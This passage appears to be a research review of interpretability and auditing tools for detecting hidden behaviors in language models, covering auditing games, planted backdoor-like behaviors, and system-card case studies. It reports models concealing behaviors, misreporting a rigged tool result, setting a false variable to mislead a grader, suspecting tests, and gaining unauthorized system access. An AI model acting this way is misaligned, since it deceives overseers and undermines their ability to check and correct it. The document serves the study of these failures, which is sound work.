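The five white-box tools were an SAE, two kinds of steering (one toward honesty and one toward confession), the *logit lens* and *activation oracles*. The logit lens translates an activation from the middle of the network directly into the words it makes most likely. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. It learns from cases where researchers already know the answer, whereas an NLA learns by reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% and that the oracles sometimes confidently made up answers.

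| Tool added to chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri reports | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, so they don't explain the network's internals. Most of their advantage came from the models trained on documents. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on 86.6% of runs with these models when the behavior was lightly concealed and 82.6% when it was strongly concealed, but averaged only about 31% with the models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behavior may reproduce them when it continues a text.

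The white-box tools also did best on models trained on documents, but only when the concealment training was light.

| Behavior learned from | Concealment training | Average change in success with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Lighter | Up 6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Lighter | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

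These effects almost cancel out. Honesty steering caused much of the harm. Judging from the overall figures, the other four white-box tools averaged about three points better than chat alone. On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

SAEs helped little on any of the four types of model, although the researchers had worked to make the SAEs' output readable. They took the 50 strongest features at each token and had a language model discard those about grammar or other low-level patterns. They then filtered out tokens whose remaining features had no common theme, using the cutoff that left the most useful evidence in tests on a separate set of 12 models.

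SAEs made a large difference in one case. A lightly concealed model trained on documents was skeptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became obvious. With 672 combinations of tool and model, a few gaps this large could arise by chance, but the agent's use of the features suggests this one was real. On the same model, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

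The comparison may understate what white-box tools can do. The agent could write its own prompts for the black-box tools, but it only saw SAE, logit lens and activation oracle results from the same 50 general prompts. If a behavior appears only when someone asks for a reward function or mentions working at Anthropic, the relevant features may not be active on any of those prompts. An auditor would normally want to examine activations from the conversation where something odd happened.

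### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a language model made ten guesses about the hidden behavior using only a tool's output. In another, a judge who knew the behavior decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

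The agent often didn't use the tools it had. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often made the target begin with words the target would probably have chosen anyway. Scaffolded text completion gives the same kind of access to the target as the plain version, but its success rate was about 23 points higher because the helper model thought up the prompts.

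Other tools distracted the agent. When it had Petri's reports, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone. Many of its questions followed up on ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, which it rarely considered otherwise. It identified deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its successes fell from 60 to 37 for a model that withholds information to protect animals. Honesty steering made targets confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued the false confessions.

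Sometimes the agent saw good evidence but didn't understand it. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The SAE gave the agent a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for cheating. Anyone who already knew about the cheating would recognize the feature as a clue, but an auditor has to infer the behavior from the feature.

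Low uplift therefore doesn't show that an explanation is false. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. A developer who rejected a tool because it gave one agent little uplift would have to test it again with a more capable agent.

### Reading the objective from activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the Oxford game to test whether an auditor could discover the motive from activations alone. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text without the invented documents. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given different combinations of the NLA, the SAE, conversation with the target and search of the training data. It won if its report showed that the target knew its odd behaviors exploited documented errors in reward models.

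According to Anthropic, the agent won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and no training data, and less than 3% of the time without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer and read that adding chocolate was a known bias of reward models. The agent could then connect the chocolate with the target's other behaviors.

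SAEs didn't reliably help in any configuration. They had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a reward-model bias. The chocolate feature was readable and accurate, but the agent could learn the same thing by asking for a recipe.

The NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training brought this knowledge out. An auditor could do the same with a real model, so the result isn't an artifact. But it doesn't show that an NLA would reveal a motive the model had never read about.

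The NLA also wasn't always the best tool. When the agent could search only the first-stage training data, which contained the documents, it often found them almost immediately by searching for "reward model". NLAs gave no benefit there and were almost a distraction. The agent did worse when it could also search the data from later training, because it assumed the problem had started there and spent most of its searches on that data. NLAs raised the success rate in that setting, but they did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agent found.

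The result depended on which layer the NLA described. The successful NLA described a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had already located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through, the usual choice, often mentioned the target's individual biases but never mentioned a reward model. They may have described their layer correctly, since the earlier research had found no such features that late either. Even a perfect reconstruction of the later layer might therefore have missed the motive. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't know which layer holds it, and would need NLAs at several layers.

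### What a clean result is worth

Most of these results concern finding leads. For a safety case, the auditor also needs to know how much to trust an audit that finds nothing. As an illustration, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behavior, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects a hidden behavior with probability d, then after a clean result the probability that the model has one is

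0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

The numerator is the chance that a behavior exists and the audit misses it. The denominator adds to this the chance that no behavior exists.

| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance of a hidden behavior after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% | AuditBench's hardest models, average over tools | 8.0% |
| 35.5% | Chat alone, all models | 6.7% |
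| 58.0% | Best tool, all models | 4.5% |
| 91% | Rate needed to reach 1% | 1.0% |

At the lowest detection rate, a clean audit barely changes the auditor's estimate of the risk. Even with the best tool, a clean result cuts the estimated risk by only a little more than half. The white-box tools' largest average gain in detection rate, from 40.2% to 46.9%, would lower the remaining risk from 6.2% to 5.6%.

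Repeating the audit helps less than it would if all behaviors were equally hard to find, because the 22.2% success rate is an average over behaviors, and some are much harder to find than others. If every run had an independent 22.2% chance of finding a given behavior, ten runs would miss it only about 8% of the time. But an agent that always found two behaviors in nine and never found the other seven would also average 22.2%, and running it again would find nothing new.

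Strictly, AuditBench's rates can't be used in this calculation, because every model it tests has a planted behavior. The agent also always submits ten guesses, so it never reports a clean result, and it is unknown what it would report about a model with nothing planted in it. False alarms make clean results less reliable. Suppose the best tool detects 58% of hidden behaviors but also flags half of the models that have none. Fewer of those models then get clean results, so the chance that a model with a clean result has a hidden behavior rises from 4.5% to 8.5%.

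Two other games did test for false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) gave an auditor five versions of Claude. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it, and two were benign. The auditor identified all five correctly within two hours, using conversations generated by an automated agent. This is encouraging, but two benign models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. A method that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

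The same game shows how a shorter account can lose decisive evidence. The automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with the models and summarized each one. These summaries almost always flagged sabotage when it occurred. But the overall reports on the models exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because many conversations with vaguer signs of misbehavior obscured the clear cases. The human auditor caught the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The agent summarized behavior rather than activations, but averaging over SAE features or NLA explanations could hide a rare warning in the same way.

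*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had less encouraging results. Its auditors tried to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability. Harmless behaviors, added as distractions, set off false alarms in several detection methods. White-box probes showed promise, but the auditors didn't trust the results because they had trouble interpreting and calibrating the probes.

### Judging tools by their results

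Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks researchers should judge tools mainly by what they achieve. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a *proxy task*, an objective test whose result would show progress toward a goal such as detecting misaligned models. Researchers should try the simplest methods first and develop complicated ones only if those fail. The team considers Marks and colleagues' game a good proxy task. The team would judge even attempts to reverse-engineer a whole network by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error". Nanda (2025) presented the same position in a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

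The team's argument draws on its own experience. It spent much of 2024 improving SAEs as measured by reconstruction at a given sparsity, and now thinks this slowed its progress. Perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but nobody could say what an SAE with a smaller but still substantial error was good for. The team learned more from practical tasks, such as comparing SAE probes with ordinary ones. It still found SAEs useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

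Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% on existing tests for misaligned behavior. The model had become good at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers took its activations and subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. They had computed that direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as SAE features. The direction was a very incomplete explanation of the model, but it showed that the 0% score was wrong.

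AuditBench supports this position, since no one could have predicted its ranking from reconstruction or readability scores, which scaffolded text completion doesn't have. The position also explains how much reconstruction error and description length matter, which the other criteria leave open. On this view, both matter only as far as they change what an investigator finds.

But a proxy task can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that recognizes only explicit admissions, such as a model thinking "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceived people strategically. The tool-to-agent gap is also a problem, because a task score doesn't show whether the tool provided no information or the agent didn't use it. Sheshadri and colleagues had to run tests without the agent to tell these cases apart.

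### How the training affects the score

The most serious objection to auditing games is that planted behaviors may be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that they or other researchers had trained on narrow subjects. They compared each model's activations with those of the original model on the first five tokens of random web pages. The average difference revealed the planted subject, even though the pages had nothing to do with it. When they added this difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cake.

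An agent with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, using at most five exchanges with each. An agent without it did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. The agent with the information got most of the specific details right for only 30% of the models. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by representing cakes all the time. Removing the trace made the models worse at predicting the planted text, as we would expect if they had overfit. Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of planted and unrelated text, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5, although some models also learned the planted facts less well.

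A model with a planted behavior may also be easy to audit simply because it shows the behavior often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless behaviors in two small models: believing false facts about baking, favoring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in discussions of the military. They adjusted seven training methods until all versions of a behavior appeared about equally often, in most cases to within six percentage points.

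The results still depended heavily on the training method. Activation oracles led an investigator to the right behavior 41.1% of the time on average for models that had learned it directly. The average was 16.3% for models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The figure was 10.8% when the researchers worked the behavior into the model's original *preference training*, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This last method is probably closer to how a fault would arise by accident. Most of these tests let the tools compare the model with its original version, which auditors of a new frontier model often can't do. SAEs gave so little usable signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of their main results.

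No simple correction makes the planted models realistic. Mixing in unrelated data lowered the activation oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Training methods that made one behavior hard to find sometimes made another easy to find. Retraining on the same data in a different order changed little, so the differences aren't just noise, though the researchers tested this for only one behavior. All of these models had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

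*How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends checking several signs of realism while planting a behavior, instead of only maximizing the behavior. In its experiments with medical models, these signs correlated with the results of later audits. It warns that researchers could optimize the signs without making the models more realistic.

Some models may barely show the behavior planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behavior on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it and clearly more often than Qwen did. The Llama-based models in Sheshadri and colleagues' main results all showed their behavior more strongly than the original Llama did, but an investigator can still fail because the planted behavior is too weak to find.

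Planting a behavior can also introduce unintended faults. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered that some of their strongly concealed models wrote imaginary replies from the user, because about 11% of the training pairs contained a user's message where the model's answer should have been. An investigator who reported these replies would have lost the game despite finding a real fault. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and reran all the experiments.

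These problems also affect black-box tools, since scaffolded text completion gets much of its lead from models trained on documents. Planted behaviors can also be harder to find than natural ones, since AuditBench's models were specially trained to conceal theirs, while many accidental faults appear openly. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether uplift on planted behaviors carries over to natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways. An auditor should give more weight to a modest uplift across all these types of model than to a large one on a single type.

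## Behaviors nobody planted

Even a tool that did well on many types of planted behavior might not work on faults that arise by accident. Researchers have tested several tools on odd behaviors that turned up in ordinary conversations. Anthropic has also published accounts of using such tools on its own models before release.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Nobody knows for certain what causes a behavior that arose by accident, so an explanation of it can't be checked against a known cause. *Would this change your answer?* instead uses *counterfactual simulatability*, a criterion that Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023. An explanation does well if it helps someone predict how changing the prompt would change the model's behavior. This is close to fruitfulness, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi define by how well an explanation predicts unseen data.

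In one example, a prompt asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = ⌊random × max⌋ + min

Here *random* is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first term is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses.

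The names "max" and "min" may have caused the model's error, or the rest of the script may have interfered. Both explanations fit in a short sentence, so length is no reason to prefer either. But they predict different results when someone edits the prompt.

| Edit to the prompt | Responses that misstate the range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% (1 of 30) |
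| Rename them to range and offset | 20% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Add a comment saying what each parameter does | 73% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |

The names are clearly the main cause. The error persists without the rest of the script and becomes more common as the names sound more like limits.

The paper's pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), automates this kind of investigation. It collects 30 responses to each of about 4,700 prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 looks for surprising behaviors that occur in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. For each behavior, the agent writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether the response misstates the range, and a separate model answers it for every later response. The agent then tries 10 to 15 edits, including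 some that test rival explanations, and a judge checks whether the results support the agent's conclusion. Each investigation costs about $1.90.

The researchers expect many of the agent's explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured effects of the edits. They turn these into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, and as false if it did so by 15 or less. The false claims are hard to spot because the agent thought each of those edits was worth trying.

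### Three tools and no uplift

To test interpretability tools, the researchers gave these claims to a second agent, the predictor, which estimated the probability that each was true. The predictor always read the conversation. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. It could question an activation oracle about a chosen passage, or get descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for up to 32 tokens per call.

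The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The scores are AUC values, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's predictions much worse. The NLA did so despite its good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who released the NLA for Gemma, report that training raised its fraction of variance explained (FVE) from 0.38 to 0.71.

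The tools gave no uplift in any of the variations the researchers tried. They varied the number of tool calls from 2 to 10 and the tokens per call from 16 to 64, but no setting changed Opus's score by more than 0.012. For short conversations, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token at once. They had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings. They also repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and on a larger set of 4,433 claims that included behaviors with vaguer causes.

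### Concepts without causes

The same kinds of tools had helped in auditing games, where planted behaviors often leave traces unrelated to the conversation. In the CHIVE conversations, the cause is usually something in the prompt. The predictor can already read the prompt, but it needs help identifying which of the many things in it caused the behavior.

NLA descriptions almost never explicitly connect a behavior to the part of the prompt that mattered. A judge model read the descriptions that the predictor had requested for 479 true claims. The descriptions usually mentioned both the behavior and that part of the prompt, but connected them explicitly for only three claims (0.6%). Reading the descriptions of every token raised the figure to 1.2%. Looser hints of a connection appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they were some evidence that a claim was true. But adding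 them to a prediction based on the conversation alone raised its score by only 0.001.

The tools did change the predictor's estimates, and sometimes improved them. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would choose differently if the prompt added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions never distinguished models that generate text from models that don't. From this, the predictor correctly inferred that the addition would make no difference, and it lowered its probability of a change from 0.50 to 0.25.

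In another conversation, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from an unrelated tool's default setting. The NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor treated the default setting as irrelevant. Its estimated probability that changing the setting would change the behavior fell from 0.56 to 0.32, although the change eliminated the behavior. The descriptions may well have been accurate about what Gemma associated with the name, but they led the predictor to overlook the cause.

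With the NLA, the predictor tended to conclude that edits would have no effect. More than four-fifths of the answers it changed switched to "no effect". Compared with when it read only the conversation, it therefore did better on edits that had no effect (81% correct, up from 74%) and worse on edits that did (63%, down from 73%). This is a warning for safety cases, which also depend on treating a factor's absence from an explanation as evidence that it had no influence.

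### What the prediction test leaves out

The predictor could read activations but not change them. The researchers excluded steering and other interventions because changing the prompt would reveal the answer, and changing the activations would nearly reveal it. An auditor doesn't have this restriction and could test any of these claims by editing the prompt and rerunning the model, which would be more reliable than any of the three tools.

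The researchers therefore present the test as a proxy. Auditors most need interpretability for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested affected its choice. It is hard to trust a tool on those questions if it can't identify causes when the answer can be checked.

The proxy is good for questions about which part of a prompt led to a behavior. It is less informative about a goal stored in the model's weights, because there may be nothing in the prompt to remove. It also leaves out rare behaviors, because CHIVE can't measure their rates reliably. Nobody knows the best possible score, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment. All three tools describe activations. The link between a cause and its effect may be easier to find in the weights or in a map of the circuit, but the researchers tested neither.

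### Asking the model itself

A model's written reasoning can also leave out the cause of its behavior. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, citing in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A reader who relied on the short, plausible explanation would have predicted the wrong result.

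The researchers also used CHIVE's results to train two Qwen models to predict whether an edit would change their own behavior. Both became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 was from reading the conversations. Their accuracy doesn't seem to require special knowledge of their own internals. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other, Qwen predicted Llama's behavior as well as Llama predicted its own, and the same was true of Llama's predictions about Qwen.

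Training the models to explain themselves in words worked less well. Their explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because they contained confident, specific statements that were often wrong. Full reports listing causes, evidence and rejected hypotheses had no consistent advantage over short paragraphs.

### Replies in Russian

Anthropic has used interpretability tools in audits where nobody knew the answer beforehand. In the *system card* for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on how it tested the model, Anthropic describes experiments with activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools in its alignment assessment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs in the audit.

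Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced the word with "champagne", which suggests that "vodka" did not trigger the switch.

The researchers found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to give too much weight to the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply mistakenly left untranslated, and they found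 such examples when they searched the training data.

This is a good example of using an explanation as a lead. The descriptions suggested a hypothesis that the researchers could check without the NLA, though none of them mentioned faulty training data. Finding the faulty examples made the hypothesis much more likely. A stronger test would be to remove them, retrain the model and see whether the switching stopped.

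### When a tool gave the wrong answer

In another test, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model computed 491 while reading the problem and later relied on that answer instead of the tool's. To check this, the researchers used an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each active SAE feature contributed to a particular output. It uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a feature became slightly stronger. If a feature has a strength of 4 and each extra unit would raise the model's score for "491" by 0.5, its estimated contribution is 2. The estimate can be wrong if larger changes don't have proportionally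 larger effects.

The graph included features for numbers ending in 91 that were active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. When the model wrote its reply, it drew on the tool's answer but more strongly on its own. The graph is useful confirmation because it comes from SAE features and gradients, so it is unlikely to repeat a mistake by the NLA's verbalizer.

But the graph only explains why the model wrote 491, not why it didn't mention 492. The NLA's descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model noticing the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. That is plausible, but it assumes the NLA mentions deception wherever it is present, which the attribution graph doesn't test.

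### Does the model suspect a test?

Tests of a model's behavior are less informative if the model acts differently when it thinks it is being tested. One of Anthropic's tests examines whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him without writing anything about a test, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

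Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed accordingly. They took 50 random tokens from each response and had a grader read the NLA's description of each. If any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test, they counted the whole transcript as aware.

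This rule is sensitive to small errors. If the NLA or the grader wrongly flagged a proportion p of tokens, independently of one another, the proportion of transcripts wrongly counted as aware would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

This is about 5% if p is one in 1,000, but about 40% if p is one in 100.

The first comparison was between tests and real use. On 10 of 16 tests, more than 5% of transcripts counted as showing awareness of being tested. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, counted as showing this awareness, and both were conversations about designing tests.

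Next, the researchers steered the model along a direction that represents being tested, which they computed from contrasting prompts, as in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding this direction raised measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness.

Finally, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, although some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

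These results show that the measure responds to signs of a test, but they are weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. An NLA that only recognized the style of an exam question would also mention tests less often after the rewriting. And if researchers add a direction that represents testing, a good NLA should describe it, whether or not the model would otherwise have suspected a test. In the grader's instructions, the researchers tried to separate references to a test from descriptions of a task's format, but found this difficult.

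The measure also missed cases where the model wrote that it suspected a test. In the blackmail test, more transcripts contained a written suspicion than the NLA measure counted as aware. Sampling is part of the reason. If 1% of the tokens in a response express the suspicion, a random sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including one. But even the NLA descriptions of tokens next to these remarks didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

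### Misleading the grader

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, found a deception that looked more deliberate. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros (small stored programs). It used one anyway, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script.

The model's written output didn't explain why the script contained a false variable. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it. A careful reader of the script could have seen that the variable was false, but the NLA added evidence about the motive. The motive matters because a model that is trying to fool its grader is more worrying than one that made a careless mistake.

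The researchers studied this kind of motive further in Opus 4.6. They added a line to its instructions that gave a reward for even numbers, and had a user ask for an odd one. Without the line, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. This shows that an NLA can reveal an influence the model doesn't write about. But the behavior was fragile: it depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. The experiment also doesn't show that the NLA was right about Mythos Preview.

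*What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports Anthropic's statement that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions and that the final model was "greatly improved", though reckless and deceptive behavior had not completely disappeared.

### Successes without a failure rate

Case reports like these show that a tool can provide a lead that holds up, but not how often it does. If auditors examine 200 unusual behaviors and publish three successful investigations, readers can't tell whether the tool was useless for the other 197, produced false leads, or failed to reveal something important that nobody has noticed since.

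It is also unclear how much the tool contributed to the successes. *Would this change your answer?* tested this for four of the published NLA cases by describing each behavior to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, without mentioning the cause, and asking for five possible explanations. Both models were released before the NLA paper, so they couldn't have learned the answers from it. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, and for the misreported tool result it was always the first guess.

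In two of the four cases, the researchers had a hypothesis before they used the NLA. One case replicated an earlier finding that Claude plans its rhymes in advance. In the other, Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 although its own calculations gave 24, and the team already suspected that the model had memorized a wrong answer during training.

The guessing test may make the causes look easier to find than they were. People who already know the cause of a behavior may hint at it when they describe the behavior, and a list of five guesses doesn't show which to investigate first. In the Russian case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were struck by how early the model represented the user as Russian, which the conversation alone wouldn't have shown. But if a capable model can usually guess the cause, auditors mainly need help choosing between guesses. The CHIVE test measures that kind of help, and the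 NLA gave no uplift on it.

### Monitoring and incident investigations

Interpretability has since become part of Anthropic's response to real incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported another case in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet. Anthropic blamed failures of operational security, along with motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

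Lindsey wrote in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had invested significantly in investigating such incidents. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the situation led to its decision. The CHIVE results suggest caution about identifying those parts, at least when investigators only read activations. Investigators can often recreate the situation, change one part at a time and see whether the model still misbehaves.

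The team is also working on white-box monitoring to catch misbehavior as it happens. Longer explanations take more compute to generate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run an NLA on every token during a full training run, and suggest that SAEs or simple probes might need little enough compute to be practical. A monitor could use a probe to select suspicious moments and an NLA to describe only those.

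Anthropic has also become more ambitious in measuring test awareness. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects test awareness to a specific choice the model made. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

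A score of 6 is a causal claim, and NLA descriptions rarely include those. The investigator may have better evidence from other tools, but the score needs the kind of check that CHIVE provides for prompts. cheema's main criticism is that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect that test awareness has on the model's behavior. A model might behave better when it suspects a test, or worse because it assumes nobody will really be harmed. Anthropic could distinguish these by suppressing the awareness and repeating the audit, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.
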